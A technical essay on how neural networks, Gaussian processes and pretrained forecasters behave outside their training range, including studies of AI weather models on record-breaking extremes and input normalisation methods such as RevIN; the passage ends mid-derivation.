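Far from the training data, a neural network's output depends on the shape of its activation, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum.

The most common textbook activation is ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph has one kink, at z = 0. If we move an input steadily in one direction, each unit eventually stays on one side of its kink, either on or off. Once all the units have settled, the network is a linear function. We can't tell from this argument how far the input must move before that happens, or what the slope will be.

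Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. Let f be the trained network, v any direction and t the distance along it. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βh for every h > 0,

where the slope β depends on the training data and on the direction. To bring the network's slope within ε of β, t needs to be of order 1/ε. The theorem assumes an idealised network that is infinitely wide and that training adjusts in infinitesimal steps.

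In experiments, the predictions of ordinary networks of various depths and widths became nearly linear just outside the training data. Straight lines fitted to these predictions explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they often extrapolated linear ones well.

Networks with tanh or sigmoid activations level off instead, because these functions are nearly flat for large inputs. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that such a network with a single input converges exponentially fast to a constant on each side of the training interval. The speed depends on the fitted weights, so the output can keep changing well outside the interval and level off at a value that never occurred in training. In *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026),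 a sigmoid network fitted to x² between −3 and 3, where the largest value is 9, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Many current models, including most transformers, use smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU. A GELU unit outputs zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The output is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, so units with positive input weights grow on the right and units with negative input weights grow on the left. A fit to a symmetric curve normally needs both kinds of unit, and 14 of the 15 GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² grew without limit on both sides. One network returned about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, where the true value is 40,000.

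Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks. When a forecaster's inputs fall only slightly outside the training range, its behaviour just beyond that range matters more than its limiting behaviour.

A network's activation function can greatly affect its forecasts even when it hardly affects the fit to the training data. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained three networks that differed only in their activation function on two years of ground settlement, then used them to forecast settlement up to year ten. All three fitted the training data to within about 2 to 3 millimetres, but their forecasts failed. The ReLU network's forecast grew linearly, while the tanh and sigmoid networks' forecasts levelled off. Networks that multiply their inputs together extrapolate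 as polynomials, according to a theorem in *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025).

### Gaussian processes and fixed grids

A Gaussian-process forecaster starts from a prior mean, its forecast in the absence of data, and adds a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. With the most common similarity function, or kernel, the similarity at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a chosen length. It is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Far from all the training inputs, the sum approaches zero and the forecast approaches the prior mean. The computed uncertainty also rises to its prior level, which gives the user some warning. Other kernels can behave differently. A linear kernel, for example, continues a straight line.

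Some pretrained forecasters had a hard limit on their outputs. *Chronos* (2024) introduced a model that treats forecasting like predicting the next word. It divides every value by s, the mean absolute value of the lookback, and assigns the result to one of 4,094 bins spaced evenly from −15 to 15. The model predicts one of these bins, so it can't forecast anything above 15s or below −15s.

For a linear trend, this ceiling is usually far above the latest values. If the lookback is 1, 2, …, 100, then s is 50.5 and the ceiling is about 757. If a series grows by 5% a step, the ceiling for a lookback of 100 values is only 3.1 times the last value, and the series passes it after 24 steps. The ceiling can also be lower than values already in the lookback. If a series is 0 except for a 1 every 50 steps, s is 1/50 and the highest possible forecast is 0.3.

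In tests on artificial series, the model continued a linear trend accurately but an exponential one poorly. *Chronos* suggests that exponential trends may have been too rare in the training data, so the grid may not be the only cause. Later versions dropped the fixed grid.

### Counting from 100 to 150

Suppose three forecasters learn from the series 1, 2, …, 100 and must continue it to 150, using each forecast as an input for the next.

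The first is a tree with a lookback of one value. Its last training example pairs the input 99 with the outcome 100. If each group contains only one example, the tree forecasts 100 for any input above 98.5, so it repeats 100 fifty times. If each group must contain five examples, the outcomes in the last group are 96 to 100, and the tree repeats their average, 98. Martínez and Frías show a similar series on which a tree forecasts 18 at every step.

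The second is a ReLU network, also with a lookback of one. It can represent the correct rule, x + 1, exactly, but training rarely finds the exact parameter values. Suppose the network fits the last training example perfectly and continues beyond it with slope s, so its forecast after x is 100 + s(x − 99). A small error in the slope then builds up because each forecast becomes the next input.

The third model is a linear autoregression on the previous two values, with no constant. The only weights that fit the training data are 2 and −1, which give the rule xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

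| Forecaster | Step 101 | Step 125 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, one example per group | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ReLU network with slope 0.98 | 100.98 | 119.4 | 131.2 |
| ReLU network with slope 1.02 | 101.02 | 132.7 | 186.3 |
| Linear autoregression | 101 | 125 | 150 |

The autoregression predicts the next value of any straight line exactly, whatever its level. If xₜ = a + bt, then 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ = 2(a + bt) − (a + bt − b) = a + b(t + 1), which is the next value. For example, after 1,000, 1,005, 1,010, it predicts 1,015.

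But the rule is very sensitive to noise. Its forecast for step 150 is x₁₀₀ + 50(x₁₀₀ − x₉₉), so it multiplies any error in the last difference by 50. If each value includes independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the forecast error is 1 + 51² + 50² = 5,102, and its standard deviation is 71. The tree's error is only about 50. A straight line fitted to all 100 values has a standard deviation of just 1.06 at step 150, because it estimates the slope from the whole record. (An autoregression fitted to noisy data would also learn less extreme weights than 2 and −1.)

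### What the training data leave open

If the linear autoregression also has a constant, infinitely many rules fit the series from 1 to 100 perfectly, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over another. One such rule is 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ and another is xₜ + 1. Both correctly continue the series to 150, but on a series that rises by 5 a step, the second rule's predictions are always 4 too low.

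*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher et al., 2026) studies this problem in general. One example compares sin(x) with a degree-nine polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Any test's ability to tell two such processes apart is also provably limited. If the processes differ by ε (root mean square) over the training inputs and the noise has standard deviation σ, no test based on n observations can identify the correct process with probability above Φ(√n ε/(2σ)) whichever one generated the data. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the limit is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Validation on held-out data from the same interval is subject to the same limit.

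The choice of inputs can determine how well a model predicts outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network to predict sin x for x between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. With x as the input, its error was 156% of the average size of the true values. An otherwise identical network given sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3%, although both networks fitted the training data equally well. Sin x and cos x repeat every 2π, so their test values fell within the range seen in training.

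A neural network can extrapolate badly even with suitable inputs. In a second experiment, networks trained on x² between 1 and 2 had to predict it out to 10. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, since log x² = 2 log x. A linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network on the same inputs had an error of 83%. The logarithm shrinks the gap between training and test inputs but doesn't close it, so the model still has to continue the line correctly.

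Rocha and colleagues argue that a model can extrapolate successfully only if it can represent the true rule and the training data single out that rule from the others the model can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but after training on three teeth it doesn't reproduce the other forty-seven. They conclude that only models with the exact rule generalise beyond their training data. This conclusion is too strict for forecasting over a limited horizon, as their own GELU network showed between −6 and 6.

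Xu and colleagues give a version of the second condition for linear rules. With enough data, their idealised ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Extrapolation errors were much larger when the researchers restricted some inputs to positive values. Sales, prices and river flows are rarely or never negative, so their raw lookbacks don't meet this condition. Two-value lookbacks from the series from 1 to 100 don't meet it either, because they all lie on one line.

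Building a repeating pattern into the activation works poorly for seasonal series. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) tested sine-based activations and the "snake" activation, x + sin²(ax), on periodic signals. The networks consistently failed to continue the signals, whether the frequency a was fixed or learned. Training often raised the frequency, and the networks used the activation as a nearly straight line to join the training points.

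Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one value at a time, failed outside the training period when they received only the date, because a future date is always a new input. They did better when they predicted each value from the previous ones, since a window of recent values from a regular seasonal series resembles earlier windows. But they had to rely on their own earlier forecasts, so their predictions gradually lost the signal's shape or timing.

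### Do deep networks revert to a constant?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of deep networks tended to approach a constant as inputs became less like the training data, which seems to conflict with linear growth. The constant was usually close to the one that minimises the average training loss, which for squared error is the mean of the training targets. A temperature forecaster that behaved like this would forecast the average temperature in its training data when given an unfamiliar lookback.

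This pattern appeared across eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. The proposed explanation is that each layer's weights respond mainly to features common in training. Unfamiliar inputs match these weights less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants that the network adds at each layer, which roughly reproduce the best constant output.

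The pattern has exceptions. Images designed to fool a digit classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant. Adding speckled noise to photographs also moved the outputs of an age-estimation network away from the constant, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to their settings. Classifiers output probabilities, which are bounded, and many deep networks contain normalisation layers that bound their internal values. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also saw the signal shrink in networks without such layers.

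The prediction also depends on how the input is unfamiliar. A rotated or blurred image has an unusual pattern but no larger pixel values, and Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of limited size. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers inputs that keep growing in a fixed direction. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying every value in the lookback by ten multiplies the output by exactly ten, so a familiar pattern at a much higher level doesn't make the signal shrink, though an unfamiliar pattern at the usual level might. The experiments included no time series, so how often forecasters revert in this way is uncertain.

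*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained forecasters Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto pull their forecasts towards the historical mean and under-react to exponential growth. This is the mean of the lookback window, not of the training data.

### Range in many dimensions

For a single input variable, a new value is inside the training range if it lies between the smallest and largest training values. A lookback of 96 values is a point in 96 dimensions, where the range is usually generalised to the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

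If the training range is the convex hull of the training inputs, nearly every new high-dimensional input falls outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier points goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 96, the threshold is about 3 trillion points.

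If all values are independent, the probability that 96 new ones all lie within the range of 1,000 earlier ones is (1,000 × 999)/(1,096 × 1,095), or 83%. Most such lookbacks therefore contain no value outside the earlier range, even though almost all of them are outside the hull of the training lookbacks.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem in collections of real images, which have more structure than points in a ball. They randomly selected some of the features that a trained network computes for each image. With 10 features, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two collections of photographs. Networks classify such images accurately, so the researchers conclude that whether an image is inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

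Distance from the convex hull of the training set may still matter. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than random points do.

The direction in which the inputs move and the model's response to movement in that direction matter most for forecasting. New noise moves a lookback a little in many directions. A change of level adds the same amount c to all 96 values, which moves the lookback far in one direction, where the training data may contain few or no examples.

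If the forecast rises by wc while the true future values rise by c, the change in level adds an error of (1 − w)c.

| Forecaster | Response w | Added error when the level rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, beyond its last split | 0 | 5 |
| AR(1) rule with φ = 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| ReLU network with slope 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Last value, or 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ | 1 | 0 |

For a linear rule, w is the sum of its weights. The AR(1) rule's error of 2 is the one-step bias found earlier for a mean shift of 5, and it doesn't depend on whether the new values are outside the training range. If the rise is a temporary fluctuation around the old mean, though, the correct w is 0.6, and 1 is too large. Instance normalisation sets w to 1 for any model, whether the rise is a temporary fluctuation or a shift in the mean.

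## Record-breaking weather as a test

A weather record falls outside the range of all earlier measurements for that place and time of year, so researchers can use records to test how learned forecasters perform beyond their training range. They have many thousands of cases because weather centres archive forecasts and outcomes for the whole globe.

If the climate were stationary and its years independent, any place would have a 1 in 40 chance of beating the highest July temperature of the previous 39 years, and the same chance of falling below the lowest. Warming changes these odds quickly. If a normally distributed temperature has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of exceeding some level, raising the mean by half a standard deviation nearly triples that chance, to 7.2%, and reduces the chance of a value at least as far below the old mean to 0.7%. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues,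 2026) cites an estimate that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

### Three learned models against a physical one

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces HRES, its high-resolution forecast, by solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The learned models take one or two global maps of the atmosphere as their lookback and predict the map some hours later. Repeating this step extends the forecast to ten days. All three learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

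The researchers divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value in 2020 beyond those limits counted as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each is one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can supply thousands. The five-to-one ratio of heat to cold is what one would expect in a warming climate. (The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts had also learned from 2018 and 2019, so some of these values were not new to it.)

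Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lower error at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days of the forecast, and forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

The learned models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted fewer records than occurred. Two days ahead, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES had an error on cold records that hardly changed with the margin, and it underpredicted heat and wind only slightly.

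Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a "structural extrapolation problem". They argue that these models interpolate between past weather patterns, so their forecasts behave as if softly capped near the most extreme value in training, while physical equations have no such limit. Decision trees do have such a cap, but these models are neural networks, whose behaviour outside the training range varies much more.

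### Why a perfect forecast falls short on records

Other researchers replied that even perfect learned models would make errors like these. Models trained on squared or absolute error are trained to predict the conditional mean or median, respectively, which lies in the middle of the likely outcomes, whereas a record is usually one of the more extreme possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature, measured from its average, is X = M + E, where M is the part that today's data determine, E is the part that nobody can predict, and the two are independent standard normal variables. The best possible forecast under squared error is M. By symmetry, M and E each average x/2 on days when X = x, so this forecast falls short by x/2 on average, which is 1 when X is 2 and 2 when X is 4. The shortfall grows with x even though M has no upper limit.

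Zhang and colleagues grouped all records beyond a given margin, and the average shortfall of such groups also grows as the threshold rises. For M, it is 1.75 among outcomes above 3, 2.21 among outcomes above 4, and 2.68 among outcomes above 5. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the result for any distribution with a finite mean. The forecast averages over high and low outcomes, but the test includes only the high ones, and raising the threshold removes the lowest of those. The proof assumes the forecaster's information is fixed, so real curves, which mix many places and dates, need not follow it exactly.

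This selection effect explains why errors grow with the margin, but not why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the two kinds of forecast have different targets. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can reach extremes that an average smooths away. In the example, such a simulation would be M + E′, where E′ is a new random draw with the same distribution as E. But this does no better than M on extreme days, because E′ is unrelated to what happens. A forecast does better on records if it has more information about E, or if it makes larger swings based on the same information.

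| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Average forecast when X = 4 | Mean squared error when X = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (the conditional mean) | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| M + E′ (one random simulation) | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1.41 × M (same spread as X) | 1.17 | 2.83 | 2.4 |
| 2 × M | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Doubling the best forecast doubles its error over all days but cuts its error by more than half on days when X is 4. A forecaster who is judged only on extreme outcomes therefore does best by exaggerating, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

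Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran two checks. They compared the models' false alarms as well as their misses, and they compared errors on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better on both checks, so the selection effect weakens their argument from growing errors more than it weakens the ranking.

### The same forecasts under different scores

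*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper also co-authored by Zhang, examines how scoring affects the ranking. It compares HRES with three learned models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on records in 2022. All four forecasts started from ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather, and were scored against that same analysis. For heat records, with all lead times combined, the models made very different kinds of mistakes.

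| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES predicted too many heat records but about the right number of cold and wind records. The learned models predicted 10% to 48% as many cold and wind records as occurred.

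When the researchers measured squared error on observed records only, HRES was generally best, as in the earlier study. They then used a score that covers all days but counts only the parts of the forecast and outcome beyond the record, and HRES was the worst of the four at longer lead times. This score penalizes false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40 degrees, the penalty is 1 for forecasting 39 when the temperature reaches 41, and 3 for forecasting 41 when it reaches 39. A city that would rather issue a needless heat warning than miss a heatwave has the opposite preference.

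A third kind of score measures how informative the forecasts are, regardless of how extreme they are. It replaces each forecast with a distribution based on the outcomes that accompanied similar forecasts. If a model usually predicts 38 degrees before a 41-degree day, for example, this step corrects the bias. The four models were much closer on this measure, with HRES ahead at short lead times and no model consistently ahead at longer ones. A separate breakdown of the errors showed that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records and differed mainly in calibration, as M and 1.41 × M do in the example.

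*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the same method in an earlier comparison for 2020, with ERA5 as the truth. GraphCast was more informative than HRES about monthly records for every variable and lead time tested. The correction was fitted to the same data used for the test, so these scores measure what a forecast could achieve after an ideal adjustment. When the researchers fitted the correction to earlier years instead, Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly kept their ranking for the most extreme 1% of values, but the loss of accuracy generally grew as the thresholds became more extreme.

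### Which data count as the truth

The choice of reference data can also reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and measured the same two-day forecasts against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. The table gives root mean squared errors on the records that appear in ERA5.

| Records | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
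|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (K) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (K) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Cold (K) | HRES | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| Cold (K) | GraphCast | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

GraphCast has a lower temperature error than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but a higher one when both are scored against the operational analysis. The same reversal appears over all days, so it isn't specific to extremes. HRES has the lower wind error against either dataset.

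In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference, using ERA5 for the learned models and the operational analysis for HRES. GraphCast had an error of 1.42 and HRES had an error of 0.87. This is a common way to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets, but here it gave HRES an advantage. The researchers had chosen the records because their ERA5 values were extreme, and a second estimate of the same weather tends to be less extreme. Heat and cold were slightly milder in the operational analysis for these events. HRES also won when the researchers scored every model against the operational analysis, but that reference favours HRES because the same forecasting system produces both.

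The two datasets often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in common. This is partly because the operational analysis has a finer grid, which captures more of the temperature differences in mountains. A learned model reproduces the characteristics of its training dataset, so a test against the other dataset counts the differences between the two datasets as errors.

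### Forecasting the chance of a record

An ensemble consists of many forecasts for the same moment, with different starting conditions or random draws, so it can represent a one-in-five chance of 41 degrees that a point forecast of 38 would leave out. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%.

The Brier score evaluates such probabilities by the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected score is 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which is smallest when p = 0.2. A score is called proper if forecasting the true probability gives the best expected result, as it does here. Scoring only the days on which a record occurred would make the Brier score improper, because the best forecast would then always be p = 1.

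Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score to compare forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physical ensemble and two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% lower (better) than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Weather services usually correct the raw output of physical models statistically, and a simple correction of this kind improved the physical ensemble's score by 14%.

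Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records exceeded every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any member of the physical ensemble had predicted even 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

This count of misses covers only days with records, so it favours ensembles that spread their forecasts widely. The statistical correction alone reduced the physical ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but it did so by making records seem too likely. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as the corrected ensemble predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the raw one predicted. The two learned ensembles had few misses and exaggerated the risk only slightly, with records occurring 0.94 to 0.97 times as often as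 they predicted.

These results used the operational analysis as the truth. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, when it is night over most of the world's land, and the learned ensembles had the better score at 84 hours. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The advantage is smaller than against the operational analysis, but it supports the main result for heat.

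### Far beyond the record

If learned models' forecasts were capped near the old record, their disadvantage should grow as the weather moves further past it. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this with four learned ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen. They measured how far the weather passed the record in standard deviations of each month's yearly extremes. Their score sums the Brier score over all thresholds beyond a chosen distance past the record, so it reflects both the chance of an extreme and its severity.

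For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physical one at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations past it. Ten days ahead, their advantage was smaller but also grew, from 2–10% to 26–46%. For cold, the learned ensembles scored better than the physical one in nearly every case, but at two days the lead of three of the four shrank as temperatures fell further below the old record.

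Wind was harder for the learned models. ArchesWeatherGen beat the physical ensemble at every lead time, no matter how far the wind exceeded the old record. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 lost their advantage at larger margins and longer lead times, and both scored about 5% worse than the physical ensemble on ten-day forecasts of wind two standard deviations beyond the record. GenCast-mini was worse than the physical ensemble throughout. Its two-day forecasts scored 29% worse at the old record and 37% worse at two standard deviations beyond it.

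The growing advantage for heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Of 5,129 heat records, only 28 went two standard deviations past the old record, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwaves. At that margin, most of the improvement came from days without such heat. The physical ensemble predicted it about eight times as often as it appeared in ERA5, so the learned ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 records, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble's. Part of the learned ensembles' advantage may also come from using ERA5 to define the records, because the physical ensemble has a slightly different climate. However, the advantage still grew with the margin in most cases with the operational analysis as the truth.

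The cold results are more direct evidence against a general cap. All four learned ensembles did better than the physical ensemble two days ahead on the 203 cases that were two standard deviations below the old record. The average error beyond that threshold was 0.38 K for WeatherNext 2 and 0.74 K for the physical ensemble.

### Storms stronger than any in training

None of these comparisons controls the models' training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled it in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by retraining FourCastNet, an earlier learned weather model, on altered versions of ERA5. From one version they removed every example with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For the control version,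 they removed the same number of examples at random but kept the strong storms.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure in ERA5 falls below 970 hPa. The models whose training data included strong storms predicted the fall in pressure fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this model predicted that the storm would weaken. It was as good as the others at predicting ordinary weather and the storms' tracks.

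The selection effect can't explain this failure, because every version was tested on the same storms with the same score. The failure is therefore much better evidence of a limit on extrapolation than errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken. But it comes from one deterministic model and one kind of weather. Wessel and colleagues recommend similar experiments that remove events from the training data, to find out how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in that data.

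Sun and colleagues also trained models on data that left out strong storms in only one ocean basin. These models regained some skill on Category 5 storms in that basin. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the model trained without strong storms there did about as well as the model trained on all the data. The model needed examples of the same kind of storm. The training data contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help because they come from mid-latitude storms, which draw their energy from a different source and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

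A flood in Dubai in April 2024 fits this explanation. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 mm of rain fell around the city in 12 hours, according to ERA5, while the training data for that area had a maximum of 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi predicted the timing but forecast less than 33 mm. The training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. The paper calls learning from such storms "translocation" and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

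Learned ensembles predict the paths of recent tropical cyclones better than their strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times. The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Google DeepMind trained another model on global weather analyses and a database of historical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) reports that this model's forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later.

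Most of the records in this dispute are local, which makes them a weaker test of extrapolation than they appear. A July temperature that breaks the record in London would be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. The learned ensembles' success on heat records shows that such models can forecast values never seen at a given place, which contradicts the claim that their forecasts are capped at the local record. It doesn't show that they can forecast a kind of event with no precedent anywhere, and FourCastNet failed to do so in the cyclone experiment. For a forecaster trained only on London's temperatures, a record in London is outside the range of the training data.

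## Removing level and scale before forecasting

Removing the level and scale of a series before forecasting, then restoring them in the forecast, reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs the forecaster receives. Classical statisticians do this with differencing and logarithms. Most of the recent neural forecasters subtract the mean of each lookback window and divide by its standard deviation.

### Differencing and logarithms

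Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous value, dₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁. The forecaster predicts future changes, and adding them to the last observed value gives a forecast of the series. ARIMA, a family of classical forecasting models, uses differencing to make a series stationary, as Liu, Wu and colleagues note in *Non-stationary Transformers* (2022).

| Violation | Effect of differencing |
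|---|---|
| Linear trend with slope b | Leaves a constant mean, b |
| Random walk | Leaves independent noise |
| Fixed yearly season | Disappears if we subtract the value from a year earlier |
| Mean shift | Leaves one unusual change, at the date of the shift |
| Variance that depends on the date | Remains |
| φ goes from 0.9 to −0.9 | Remains, and the variance of the changes rises from 0.2 to 3.8 |

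In the last row, every value has variance 1, so a change has variance 2(1 − φ). A histogram of the changes would therefore show the reversal, unlike a histogram of the values.

Logarithms turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. If a series grows by 5% a step, its logarithm rises by about 0.049 a step, and differencing leaves a constant. Logarithms also even out fluctuations that grow with the level. If a shop's sales vary by 10% around 100 and later by 10% around 1,000, their logarithms have the same spread at both times. Taking logarithms doesn't help when the variance changes for other reasons, as in the oil prices with calm and turbulent regimes. It also works only for positive values.

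If the logarithm of a future value is normally distributed, converting a forecast back by exponentiating the mean of the logarithm gives the median of the value. When the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of the value is 13% higher than this median and is the better forecast under squared error.

Differencing a series that is already stationary discards information. If the series is independent noise eₜ with variance 1 around a fixed level, forecasting that level gives an MSE of 1. The changes, eₜ − eₜ₋₁, have variance 2, and neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5 because each shock is added in one change and subtracted in the next. The changes show how the values in the lookback differ from each other, but not how far they are from the long-run level. Without that level, the best forecast from n values is their average, which has an MSE of 1 + 1/n.

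This MSE is 1.5 for two values but only 1.01 for 96, so over-differencing adds little error if the forecaster has a long lookback and learns the negative correlation. A forecaster that treats the changes as independent repeats the last value and has an MSE of 2.

### Reversible instance normalisation

*Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift* (Kim et al., 2022) introduced RevIN, the method that most neural forecasters now use. An "instance" is a single lookback window, such as 13, 19, 21, 27.

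1. Compute the mean, 20, and the standard deviation. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, so the standard deviation is 5.
2. Subtract 20 from each value and divide by 5, which gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.
3. Pass these numbers to the forecaster, which returns a forecast on the same scale, say 1.6.
4. Multiply by 5 and add 20. The final forecast is 28.

RevIN also multiplies the normalised values by a learned number α and adds a learned number β before step 3, then reverses both operations afterwards. Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the values in a lookback are equal.

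Ordinary preprocessing uses one mean and one standard deviation from the whole training set. These are out of date after a mean shift, so RevIN computes new ones for every lookback window. *NoRIN* (2026) calls RevIN a near-universal component of modern forecasting models.

### Why a new level alone does no harm

Suppose the same forecaster receives 230, 290, 310, 370, which are the values of the first lookback multiplied by 10, with 100 then added to each. The mean is 300 and the standard deviation is 50, so the normalised values are the same as before. The forecaster returns 1.6 again, and the final forecast is 300 + 50 × 1.6 = 380, which is ten times the earlier forecast of 28, plus 100.

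The same relation holds for any forecaster g, however complicated. Let m(x) and s(x) be the mean and standard deviation of a lookback x whose values are not all equal. The full procedure is

f(x) = s(x) g((x − m(x))/s(x)) + m(x).

Now replace x with ax + b, where a is positive.

1. The mean becomes a m(x) + b.
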